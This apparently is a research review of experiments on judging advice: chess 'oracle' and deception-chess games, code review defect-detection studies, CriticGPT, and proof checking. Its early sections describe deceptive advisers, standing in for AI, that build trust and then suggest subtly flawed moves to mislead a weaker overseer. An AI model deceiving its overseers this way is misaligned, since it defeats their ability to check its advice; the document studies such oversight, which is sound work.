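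## Experiments in which chess players judge advice

Records of ordinary chess games do not show how players judge moves that somebody else proposed. In an experiment, a researcher can observe these judgments, and can also give bad advice on purpose, find out what the player would have done alone, and ask why the player accepted or rejected a move. Few researchers have run such experiments, and most of the experiments have been small.

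### The chess-oracle proposal

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving a chess player advice from an "oracle", a program that plays far better than the player but can only send messages. Some oracles would be designed to help the player win and others to make the player lose. The player would know the odds of getting each kind, but not which kind they had. Deceptive oracles would be common enough that ignoring all advice would be better than following all of it, so the player could benefit only by telling good advice from bad.

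In one version of the design, the player chooses a move before hearing the advice and must then either keep it or switch to one the oracle proposed. This shows whether the advice changed the player's choice. Miller and colleagues add that a player in a nearly hopeless position should follow even a suspect oracle, because the player has little to lose. Accepting bad advice in such a position is therefore not evidence that the player failed to see it was bad.

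Obvious blunders expose a deceptive oracle, so it has to suggest moves that look good to a human but turn out badly a few moves later. The flaws in these moves need a subtlety threshold above the player's rating. A player may also reject an honest oracle's advice, because the strongest move can look strange.

An adviser's past advice is not a reliable guide to honesty either. Miller and colleagues imagine a game in which an adviser twice recommends a door to open, and one door hides a great prize. A deceptive adviser would never reveal the prize just to earn trust, so an adviser who reveals it must be friendly. But if another door holds a trap that works only on the second turn and does more harm than the prize does good, a deceptive adviser would reveal the prize first to earn trust. Chess resembles the version with the trap, since one blunder can undo twenty good moves.

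### Deception chess

People on the internet forum LessWrong played a version of this game in 2023, with humans as the advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a weak player faced a computer opponent and discussed the moves in an online chat with three stronger players. Two of the three were secretly trying to make the weak player lose. A second game followed with different people.

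| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | about 800–900 | new to chess |
| Advisers | about 1500–1600 | about 1900 |
| Computer opponent | about 1200–1300 | 1400, probably inflated |
| Time limit | 3 hours, about 2.5 used | 3 hours, just over 2 used |
| Result | win | loss |

The ratings for the first game are Zane's rough estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale, and those for the second are from Chess.com, so the columns are not directly comparable.

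In the first game, the player, Alex, accepted one clearly bad suggestion from a deceptive adviser, a pawn advance on move 17. Zane, the honest adviser, missed the reply that attacked White's bishop and so didn't object. Alex later rejected a king move that the same deceptive adviser suggested repeatedly and that everybody else thought was bad.

On move 21, Zane, one of the two deceptive advisers, sincerely recommended a queen move that turned out to be the worst advice of the game. Aphyer, the other deceptive adviser, also believed the move was good but invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex trusted Aphyer and played something safer. Engine analysis afterwards showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. On move 30, Zane recommended a sacrifice that would have led to a won endgame, but Alex rejected it because it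 looked suspicious.

Alex won the game but was 70% confident that Aphyer was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to build trust with mostly good advice and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that Aphyer never had the chance. Judging advisers is therefore a separate skill from judging moves.

In the second game, the player, Max, rejected the honest adviser's recommendation to trade queens and followed the deceivers instead. Five moves later, one deceiver urged him to take a rook with a knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but Max was short of time and took the rook at once, which let White capture his queen. Max said afterwards that he was sure the adviser who had urged the capture was lying, but he had not realised that there were two liars. The advisers could discuss little beyond the next move or two with a beginner, so they argued from general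 principles. The honest adviser found it hard to make a better case than the liars this way.

Max was also unfamiliar with chess notation. On move 15 the advisers suggested moving one pawn and he moved another by mistake. Zane thought this confusion and the short time limit spoiled the comparison with people supervising AI. One commenter replied that people who rely on experts are often confused about the basics, and that good advisers should anticipate and prevent such errors. Another objected that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if every adviser were honest.

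Whether the player's confusion should count depends on what the game is meant to measure. It should count in a test of whether a novice with advisers can reach a good result, but not in a hit rate, because a player who moves the wrong pawn has not judged the suggested move. A few games with the same player and only honest advisers would show how much of the loss came from confusion and how much from deception, but nobody played them, and Zane never organised a third game.

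### Several readers, the same positions

Each of those games put one person in positions that nobody else faced. Richard Willis's *AI debate* (2023) came closer to a proper comparison by asking readers of the forum to choose between two moves in each of two fixed positions. Willis wrote the arguments for both sides, as an honest adviser and a deceptive one.

Five readers judged the first position. Three of them, rated about 2100, 1900 and 1450 on different scales, chose the deceptive adviser's move. A reader rated about 1400 leaned towards the honest adviser, and so did a fifth, who guessed that such an unnatural-looking move must have come from an engine. These answers are very weak evidence about the effect of skill, because the deceptive adviser's move was only slightly worse and still left Black with the better position.

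The second position contained a real blunder, a pawn move that turned an advantage of about two pawns into a deficit of about two. Readers could question both advisers. The reader rated 1450 questioned them at length and then chose the blunder, 75% confident that the adviser recommending it was honest. This reader had asked about several replies but never about the refutation, a pawn capture that the deceptive adviser had mentioned and dismissed. Even after seeing the engine's analysis, the reader could not understand why Black was winning six moves later. The reader rated 1400 leaned against the blunder, but because they suspected that the deceptive adviser had ignored a different reply.

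### Right and wrong advice in larger studies

Larger experiments often measure trust in advice rather than the ability to judge it. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) built an AI-based decision aid and combined a survey with observations of users in an online experiment. People with more expertise in the task trusted the aid less. They may have been better at seeing its mistakes, or just more willing to reject its suggestions.

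An experiment with no wrong advice cannot distinguish between these explanations. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes such an experiment, in which about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games under three conditions. It compared kinds of signal from a highly accurate AI, so a player who followed every recommendation would have done well.

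The most useful data come from advice given by people. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested 102 tournament players in Lebanon. Each player evaluated 20 positions by choosing one of four answers: a large or a small advantage, for White or for Black. The players had eight minutes for ten positions, then saw an adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. One adviser, an International Master rated 2335, was right on 75% of the positions. The other, a casual player, was right on 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

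Good advice helped the higher-rated and lower-rated halves of the sample equally. The share of correct answers rose from 41.2% to 50.8% in the higher half and from 32.9% to 42.5% in the lower half. After poor advice, the share fell from 42.4% to 38.4% in the higher half and from 29.4% to 26.1% in the lower half, but drops of that size could be due to chance.

Some players knew how strong each adviser was. The others knew only that the advice was equally likely to come from either adviser. The table shows how often players adopted the adviser's answer when it differed from their own.

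| Players | Strong adviser, identified | Weak adviser, identified | Adviser not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated half | 39.2% | 14.0% | 27.3% |
| Higher-rated half | 42.5% | 9.5% | 15.3% |

Players made good use of the adviser's strength when they knew it, but Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that players could otherwise tell good advice from bad. In a regression that controlled for the player's rating and the position, players who did not know who was advising them kept their first answer about 2 percentage points less often when the adviser was the master, a difference well within the margin of error. When players knew who the adviser was, the gap was about 19 points.

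The higher-rated players were less willing to take advice from a stranger. In signal detection terms, their criterion for rejecting advice was lower, but there is no sign that their sensitivity was higher. They would have looked better at resisting bad advice if the experiment had used only the weak adviser, and worse at accepting good advice if it had used only the master.

These results concern advisers of different quality, not individual right and wrong answers, since the master was wrong a quarter of the time. The advisers also gave no reasons. The players judged the size of an advantage, and someone who cannot tell whether White is ahead by 0.7 or 2.4 pawns may still see that a move loses a knight.

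### Recognising a better move without being able to find it

Alex, the winner of the first deception game, said that judging the suggested moves was much easier than thinking of good ones. The advisers had proposed many moves that he recognised as good but would not have considered. His win fits this, since the Elo formula gives a player rated 400 points below the opponent an expected score of only 0.09. But it was one game, the ratings were guesses, and the deceivers gave good advice for much of it.

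The reader rated 1450 in Willis's test had a similar experience at first. This reader had not thought of the better move in the first position but favoured it on seeing it. The honest adviser then defended it with a line too long to check, and the reader became suspicious and switched to the other move. An evaluator who recognises a good move evidently loses confidence in it easily when the reasons for it are too hard to follow.

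Bouacida and colleagues calculated how players would have scored after the master's advice if they had always recognised the correct answer when either they or the master had given it. The lower half would have scored about 81% and the higher half about 84%, but they actually scored 42.5% and 50.8%. Players therefore often failed to choose the right answer even when they had seen it, at least when it came without an explanation.

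Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, used only programs to study the choice between moves. One team member was the Maia network that imitates players rated 1900. The other, about as strong, was a version of Leela, an engine that learned chess only by playing itself. When they disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, and the table gives the share of available points it won.

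| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Stockfish as manager, searching one move ahead | 48% |
| Stockfish as manager, best result at greater depths | 50% |
| Network trained on the team's results | 54% |
| Program that simulated the rest of the game | 80% |

Making the Stockfish manager much stronger hardly helped, although at its greatest depth it would have scored 94% choosing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to Stockfish evaluating each move as if Stockfish will play the rest of the game. A move that is best for Stockfish may be a mistake for Maia if it needs precise follow-up. The same difficulty could affect a master who judges moves for a novice. The last row exaggerates what better judgment could achieve, because the program in that row had exact information about how the opponent would reply.

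The results for the two realistic managers don't show that a chooser can recognise a move it could not find. One manager, Stockfish searching deeply, could find better moves than either team member. The other, a trained network, was not given the proposed moves and learned only which kinds of position suited Maia and which suited Leela. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither manager's team did better than Leela alone.

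Tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 inspired the experiment. In them, humans who chose moves with the help of engines beat both unaided humans and unaided engines. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a 2022 study that found that players' results in these human-engine teams did not correspond to their results in ordinary tournaments. This might mean that weak players can judge engine moves well, but the study suggests that other skills, such as configuring the software, may explain it.

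### The missing experiment

Measuring a detection curve for chess moves requires many people across the rating range to judge the same sound and flawed moves. The Lebanese experiment had enough people to make a start, but it used only 20 positions, and nearly half the players had no rating. The other experiments with deceptive advice involved only a handful of people.

Researchers could recruit 100 players in each of eight rating bands from 800 to 2400, using ratings from a single pool. Each player would judge 20 moves from a set of 100 flawed ones and 20 from a set of 100 sound ones, in varying combinations. Every move would receive 160 judgments, 20 from each band. If a flaw's threshold were near the middle of the range and its detection curve were as steep as Elo's, these judgments would locate the threshold to within about 80 rating points in either direction. Each band's false-alarm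 rate would be based on 2,000 judgments of sound moves. The Wharton experiment suggests that researchers can recruit players over such a wide range, including some with titles.

The sound moves should include sacrifices and odd-looking retreats, because otherwise players could score well by objecting to anything unusual. Participants should not learn who proposed a move, since the Lebanese players relied heavily on that information. Participants should rate their suspicion on a scale, so that the researchers can compare the bands at the same false-alarm rate. They should then name the reply that punishes the move, so that the researchers can separately count objections made for a bad reason.

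Asking players for their own move first would show whether they could have found a better move than the advised one, but it might also make them defend their choice. The researchers could ask a random half of the players and compare the two halves. A further group could receive short arguments for each move, some honest and some misleading. This would measure how far an argument shifts the detection threshold for a flaw that players had already judged without one.

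## Code review experiments with known defects

Software researchers have long run experiments in which many people judge the same flawed work, which chess research lacks. In *code review*, programmers read a colleague's proposed change to a program and comment on any problems before it goes in. These experiments are weakest in how they measure skill, because programmers have nothing as good as a chess rating.

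### How an experiment counts detections

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, used a typical design. They planted defects in two changes from an open-source Pac-Man game. One change contained four bugs and two maintainability issues, such as misleading names, which make code harder to work with but don't break it. The other contained five bugs and three maintainability issues. The 92 participants each reviewed one or both changes in a web browser.

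One researcher then compared every comment with the list of defects. A comment counted as a hit only if it was in the right place and correctly identified the problem, which is a stricter standard than noticing that something is wrong. A second researcher scored the comments independently, and the two agreed closely. Reviewers found between 28% and 33% of the bugs in the main program, depending on which files they saw and in what order.

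False-alarm rates are harder to measure. In a chess experiment, researchers can show players 20 sound moves and count the objections. A code reviewer can comment on any line or combination of lines, so there is no obvious number of sound items to divide by. Researchers can report the number of false reports per review or the share of comments that are unfounded, but neither is a false-alarm rate. They could also include some changes with no known defects and count how often reviewers report a defect in them. None of the experiments with human reviewers described here did this, so they report hit rates but no false-alarm rates.

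### Planted and natural defects

Researchers can count planted defects exactly, but a bug a researcher invents may be easier or harder to see than one a programmer made and then overlooked. Planted bugs are also usually closer together than real ones. Spadini and colleagues spaced them closely on purpose, because an experiment with few bugs needs many more participants and reading speed would matter more if people had to read a lot of correct code. A reviewer who has already found two bugs in a short change may search the rest more carefully than they would at work.

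In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) worked around the lack of a full list of natural defects for one of their programs. They used a record of the faults its programmer had made during development and put those faults back into the finished code. The faults were natural in origin, but the researchers knew where they all were. This method still leaves out the subtlest faults, because a fault can be put back only if somebody has already found it.

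### Students and professionals

Basili and Selby tested 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs contained 34 faults, most of them natural. Each participant worked on three programs, using a different method for each: reading the code and working out what each part did, testing the program against its specification without seeing the code, and designing tests that executed every statement. The professionals found 16 percentage points more of the faults by reading code than they did on average with the two testing methods.

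The researchers sorted the professionals into three levels of expertise, based on their years of experience, their degrees and their managers' suggestions.

| Level | People | Average experience | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 13 | about 6 years | 1.5–13.5 years |
| Intermediate | 11 | 10.9 years | 3.5–17.5 years |
| Advanced | 8 | 15.0 years | 9.5–20.5 years |

The advanced group found more faults than the junior and intermediate groups. Those two groups did not differ reliably from each other, although their average experience differed by almost five years. The two levels of students did not differ reliably either, although one averaged less than one year of professional work and the other between three and four. These comparisons combine all three methods, so they do not describe code reading alone.

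Across the whole study, the correlation between years of experience and the number of faults found was only 0.22, so experience accounted for about 5% of the variation. The correlation with faults found per hour was higher, at 0.41. Experienced people worked faster but also tended to spend less time on the task, which would have reduced their advantage in total faults found. If everyone had been given the same fixed time, the number of faults found might have risen more steeply with experience.

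Basili and Selby also asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. Their estimates correlated well with the true share after code reading (0.79), but were unrelated to it after testing against the specification. Participants who ran tests overlooked about 30% of the faults that their own tests had made visible, so evidently people can see a program's incorrect output without noticing that it is wrong.

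### Differences between experienced reviewers

Reviewers with similar experience can still differ greatly. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) followed 88 formal reviews over 18 months at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone-switching software. The defects arose naturally during development. For each review, the researchers randomly drew a team from a pool of 11 developers, and they varied the number of reviewers and the number of separate teams. Neither had a significant effect on the number of defects found. But the researchers stopped using single reviewers early because these reviews found the fewest defects, so the team-size result mainly compares two reviewers with four.

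Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) looked for what did explain the results in a second analysis of the same reviews, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. Their figures imply that the size and function of the code accounted for about 28% of the variation in defects found, the presence or absence of two of the 11 reviewers for another 18%, and the organisation of the review for about 2%. About half remained unexplained.

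The 18% is probably too high, because the researchers chose those two reviewers for their large effect on the results. Even so, all 11 reviewers had worked at the company for at least five years, had similar backgrounds and were trained in reviewing. The researchers had no measure of experience to analyze, and years of experience might not have distinguished these reviewers anyway.

Two of the reviewers raised few issues of any kind, and two others raised many, most of which the team rejected at the review meeting. Some of the differences in defects found may therefore reflect how readily reviewers raised issues, as well as how well they could tell good code from bad.

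### Missed security flaws

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some developers may have had a lower threshold for reporting a problem, or some may have spent longer on the review.

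Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, compared two vulnerabilities that both arise because the program trusts whatever the user enters. In one version of a code change, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could alter the command. This is SQL injection, a standard textbook example. In the other, the program accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. Each of the 146 participants reviewed one version without knowing that the study was about security. The researchers then told them that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again.

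| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that is the ratio of the odds. The ratio of the hit rates is about three. The comparison varies the flaw's subtlety while keeping its cause and the surrounding code almost the same. Reviewers who caught the SQL injection often said it was common and easy to notice, so much of the difference may come from having seen the pattern before.

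Years of professional experience did not significantly predict who found the vulnerability in the first review. Two significant predictors were how often participants said they had reviewed code in the past year and how actively they said they considered vulnerabilities when writing code. Both results are plausible but only moderately strong. The researchers tested about two dozen variables, so about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

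Some reviewers who missed a flaw at first found it after the warning, so they were capable of seeing it. But the warned reviewers also got a second look at the code, and no group got a second look without a warning, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

A later experiment avoided this problem by giving different people different instructions from the start. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups. One group received no special instructions, one was told to focus on security, and two were told to focus on security using a checklist. The planted flaws were an error message that revealed sensitive information and the use of an unsafe encryption method. They report that the instruction to focus on security made detection eight times more likely. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further,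 and this was true even of the one tailored to the flaws in the code. An instruction like this may also lower reviewers' criterion for reporting a flaw, so the higher hit rate alone does not show greater sensitivity.

### Why years of experience can give a flat curve

The chance of catching a flaw can rise steeply with a reviewer's skill yet barely change with years of experience. Suppose that researchers could measure skill directly and that reviewers of average skill caught a particular flaw 50% of the time. With a logistic slope of 1.5 per standard deviation of skill, reviewers one standard deviation below average would catch it 18% of the time, and those one standard deviation above would catch it 82% of the time.

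Now suppose the researchers know only each reviewer's years of experience, and that experience has a correlation of 0.2 with skill. Reviewers one standard deviation above average in experience are then, on average, only 0.2 standard deviations above average in skill, and their skill varies almost as much as that of reviewers in general. If skill follows a normal distribution, their hit rate is about 55%, compared with about 45% for reviewers one standard deviation below average in experience.

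The weak measure also makes the difference much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between hit rates of 45% and 55%, researchers would need almost 400 reviewers in each group if each judged one flaw. With the direct measure, about a dozen in each group would be enough. Studies of 30 to 150 people that found no significant effect of experience are therefore weak evidence about whether skill matters.

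Years of experience could correlate weakly with skill for several reasons. People may learn most of what they need in the first few years. Someone with 15 years of experience may have spent them writing code and rarely reviewed anyone else's. Many samples also contain few beginners. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, 105 of the 146 participants had at least three years of professional experience.

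Experience may also change what reviewers look for. Spadini and colleagues found no significant effect of professional experience on the share of bugs found. But for maintainability issues in the main program, the odds of finding one fell by about a quarter with each step up the study's six-step scale of experience, from none to more than ten years. The researchers suggest that professionals concentrate on bugs. If so, the decline reflects their priorities, and they might have found more maintainability issues if that had been their only task.

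### Other measures of reviewer skill

A better measure would be closer to the task, such as the number of reviews a person has completed or their knowledge of the *module*, the part of the program that the change affects. Someone who knows what the neighbouring code depends on may see at once that a change will break it, while a better programmer from another team may not. The briefing *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, which covers 18 studies, reports that expertise in the relevant part of the system was a good indicator of review quality in several large projects. It also includes an experiment that compared students in their twenties and forties and found no difference by age or development experience.

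Module knowledge has a drawback as a scale of skill, because the same person can be an expert on one file and a novice on the next. A curve plotted against it would show how detection varies with familiarity, but researchers could not use it to predict how a reviewer would do on an unfamiliar program. Experiments often deliberately exclude this knowledge by using code that no participant has seen.

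The most direct measure of a reviewer's skill is their hit rate on other planted flaws. Researchers could plant 20 flaws, rank reviewers by how many of the first ten they catch, and plot the hit rate on the other ten against that score. They would need a fairly long test, because ten flaws can distinguish only reviewers of very different skill. For example, a reviewer with a true hit rate of 30% will catch two, three or four flaws out of ten only about 70% of the time.

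A single flaw is a poor test of a reviewer's skill, as the 2021 experiment shows. Braz and colleagues had also planted an ordinary bug in the code, which about half of the participants found. Their results imply that the odds of finding the vulnerability were about 1.4 times as high for participants who found this bug as for those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 4.2. The data are therefore consistent with bug-finding and vulnerability-finding being closely related skills or entirely separate ones.

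### Field studies of review and later defects

Large software projects keep records of who reviewed each change and which bugs appeared later. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues used such records from Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. For each change that fixed a bug, they found the lines it removed or replaced, and counted the change that had last touched those lines as the source of the bug. By this method, reviewers had approved a change that introduced a bug in 54% of 28,127 reviews in 2013.

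Reviewers who had completed more reviews approved fewer buggy changes, though the size of the effect varied across parts of the project. If the researchers used natural logarithms, their results imply that a reviewer with 1,000 past reviews would approve a buggy change about 6 percentage points less often than one with 10, for otherwise similar changes. The difference would be about 18 points in Firefox for Android, although experience with the particular module had a smaller, opposite effect there. Reviewers missed more bugs when changes were larger and when the queue of waiting reviews was longer. Together, these factors explained only 12% to 17% of the variation.

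In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues studied six releases of two other large projects, Qt and OpenStack. They counted developers as inexperienced with a module if they had contributed no more than 5% of its changes and no more than 5% of its reviews. Modules where more of the contributors were inexperienced were more likely to have defects after release, and the relationship was significant in five of the six releases after the researchers controlled for factors such as module size. Counting only authorship would have misclassified many developers, because 13% to 58% of those who had written little of a module had done a substantial share of its reviewing.

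Neither study can provide a hit rate. The Mozilla data cover only changes that reviewers approved, so they show how many flawed changes got through but not how many the reviewers stopped. For example, finding bugs in 540 of 1,000 approved changes would be consistent with a hit rate of 10% if reviewers had caught 60 other flawed changes, or 90% if they had caught 4,860. Thongtanunam and colleagues' data are even less suited to estimating a hit rate, because they link defects to whole modules and not to the reviewer who missed them.

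The records of later bugs are also incomplete. Code with an undiscovered flaw counts as sound, and Mozilla's tracking system does not distinguish bug reports from feature requests. When Kononenko and colleagues checked a sample of the changes that their method had linked to bugs, they found that 9% of the links were wrong because they involved only comments, blank lines or formatting.

Finally, projects do not assign reviewers at random. Mozilla requires an additional review by a highly experienced developer for changes to its core infrastructure, which are probably harder to check. This would make experts look worse than they are. But the briefing on human factors cites a study suggesting that experienced reviewers do not handle the contributions of new developers. If newcomers write more bugs, less experienced reviewers review more flawed changes and will look worse even if they catch the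 same share of bugs.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

*Capture-recapture* estimates the number of undiscovered defects from the overlap between the defects that different reviewers find. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that two people independently review the same program. The first finds 12 defects and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second reviewer thus caught 6 of the first reviewer's 12, a hit rate of 50%. If that rate holds for all the defects, the second reviewer's 10 are half of the total, which must be 20. The general formula is

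total = (first reviewer's defects × second reviewer's defects) / defects found by both.

Together the two reviewers found 16 different defects, so about 4 remain.

The method assumes that every defect is equally easy to find, but researchers studying subtlety expect some defects to be harder to find than others. Suppose two reviewers check a program that has 10 obvious defects, each of which a reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, each of which a reviewer catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 9 obvious defects and 2 subtle ones, and the two have about 8.3 defects in common, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15, when the true number is 30. It also puts each reviewer's hit rate at 75% instead of 37%. The estimate mostly describes the obvious defects, and it makes the review look almost complete when more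 than half of the defects remain.

Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite error. Their findings overlap less than chance would predict, so the estimated total number of defects is too high. If they find no defects in common, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues considered capture-recapture for the Lucent reviews but rejected it, partly because reviewers often found completely different sets of defects. It is therefore puzzling that team size had no significant effect, since four reviewers who rarely find the same defects should find more in total than two reviewers would. Differences between the pieces of code may have hidden the effect, or people in larger teams may have searched less carefully.

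Planted flaws offer another way to estimate the total. If reviewers catch 8 of 10 planted flaws and also find 12 natural ones, the program probably had about 15 natural flaws, assuming the two kinds are equally hard to find. If the planted flaws are easier to find, this method also underestimates how many flaws remain.

### AI reviewers

Researchers can also score language models' code reviews against known defects. An early example is CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to critique code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). To create training data, the researchers had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. On code with ChatGPT's own natural errors, human judges preferred the models' critiques to those written by people in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the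 code.

The models also reported problems that did not exist. The researchers could adjust how many problems a critique raised, which in signal detection terms meant moving the criterion. Critiques that raised more problems caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer invented ones, an advantage that a comparison of hits alone would not have shown.

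The models in that study are now old, but the same kind of adjustment would let researchers compare stronger and weaker AI reviewers at equal false-alarm rates. This is much more practical with models than with people, because a model can review hundreds of changes at several settings without getting tired or remembering the earlier ones.

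## Proof checking by students, mathematicians and machines

Anyone who doubts a proof written in prose has to check it by reading, because they can't run it like code. In small studies, education researchers have given the same short arguments to undergraduates and research mathematicians and asked whether each one proves its theorem, so both groups have judged the same flaws.

### Six arguments, judged by students and mathematicians

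Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student judged four arguments that earlier students had written for the same theorem, which is that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. One argument is valid. It observes that a number that is not a multiple of 3 must have the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and shows that the square of either is one more than a multiple of 3. Selden and Selden count the other three as flawed:

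- The odd-even argument treats odd and even numbers separately, which has nothing to do with multiples of 3, and doesn't justify the conclusion in either case.
- The gap argument writes n × n = 3x and concludes at once that 3 divides n, without giving a reason.
- The converse argument begins by writing n as 3m, which assumes the conclusion. At most it shows that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n².

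Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave eight mathematicians these four arguments and then up to four harder ones, including a flawed argument about prime numbers. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tested 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 mathematicians at Loughborough University on the same four arguments, plus the one about primes and a new one from calculus. The table shows how many readers rejected each argument.

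| Argument | Students, first verdict (Selden and Selden) | Students, final verdict (Selden and Selden) | Students (Inglis and Alcock) | Mathematicians (Inglis and Alcock) | Mathematicians (Weber) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 8 |
| Odd-even | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 18 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Gap | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 18 | 7 of 12 | 5 of 8 |
| Converse | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
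| Primes | – | – | 10 of 18 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Calculus | – | – | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 | – |

Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes: the odd-even argument, the converse argument and the one about primes. The mathematicians in the two studies rejected these on all 60 occasions, while the Loughborough students rejected them 48% of the time.

The two Loughborough groups were about equally likely to reject the valid argument (39% of the students and 42% of the mathematicians), so the mathematicians' higher hit rate does not come from a greater readiness to object. The students' sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.2, close to guessing. The mathematicians' hit rate of 100% would make d′ infinite, so researchers often add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of trials when calculating each rate. With that correction, the mathematicians' d′ was about 2.4. Both d′ values are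 rough because each group's false-alarm rate comes from a single argument.

In Selden and Selden's study, only 46% of the students' verdicts at first reading were correct, which Selden and Selden compare to chance. But students could also answer "unsure", and did so 28% of the time. They rejected the flawed arguments in 10 of 24 readings, and none of them rejected the valid one. The interviewer, who also taught their course, then asked them questions and explained some conventions of proof writing, but did not tell them which arguments were valid. By the end of the interview, when they had to decide, they rejected the flawed arguments in 18 of the 24 readings, and still none of them rejected the valid one. The students could apparently tell flawed arguments from sound ones to some degree, although eight readings of one valid argument are weak evidence of how often they would wrongly reject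 valid arguments.

Letting the mathematicians leave an argument undecided also affected Weber's results. Three of his harder arguments were valid. In 13 readings of these, the mathematicians accepted the argument eight times, called it "probably valid" once and could not decide four times. If Weber had forced a choice, some of those four undecided readings might have become false alarms.

A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. Weber describes a 2005 study he did with Alcock, in which 13 undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six of them (46%) rejected the proof, but only two of the 13 (15%) did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

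### A false line about prime numbers

The flawed argument about primes claims to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that there are only finitely many such primes, and call them p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
2. Multiply them together and add 4. The result, a, also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.
3. Every number that leaves a remainder of 1 is divisible by a prime that leaves a remainder of 1.
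4. None of the listed primes divides a, because each divides the product but not the 4.
5. So no prime of the required kind divides a, which contradicts line 3.

Line 3 is false. When divided by 4, 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor is 3. More generally, the product of any two numbers that leave a remainder of 3 leaves a remainder of 1. The argument fails even for short lists of primes. If the list contained only 5 and 13, a would be 69, which is 3 × 23, and both of those primes leave a remainder of 3.

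A reader who knows division with remainders can find the flaw by testing the line on a few numbers. Repairing the proof takes more knowledge. One repair replaces a with (2p₁p₂…pₙ)² + 1, but showing that every prime divisor of this number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 requires a result from a course in number theory. Because the theorem is true, a reader cannot find the flaw by checking whether the conclusion is wrong.

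All 20 mathematicians rejected this argument, compared with 10 of the 18 students. Because only 20 mathematicians were tested, the true rejection rate among similar mathematicians could still be as low as about 86%. The data include nobody between a first-year student and a research mathematician, so they show that detection improves with skill, but not at what level or how steeply.

Readers of intermediate skill might spot the error less often than either weaker or stronger readers. The proof closely resembles a well-known proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the well-known proof, the line corresponding to line 3 is true, because the product of numbers that leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1. A student who has learned that proof might accept the false line because it looks familiar, as some stronger chess players may blunder by applying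 a rule of thumb where it fails. Testing second- and third-year students would show whether the hit rate dips at this level.

### How mathematicians check a step

Inglis and Alcock used cameras built into the screen to record where students and mathematicians looked. Both groups spent about the same total time reading, but the students spent 55% of that time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians' eyes moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines.

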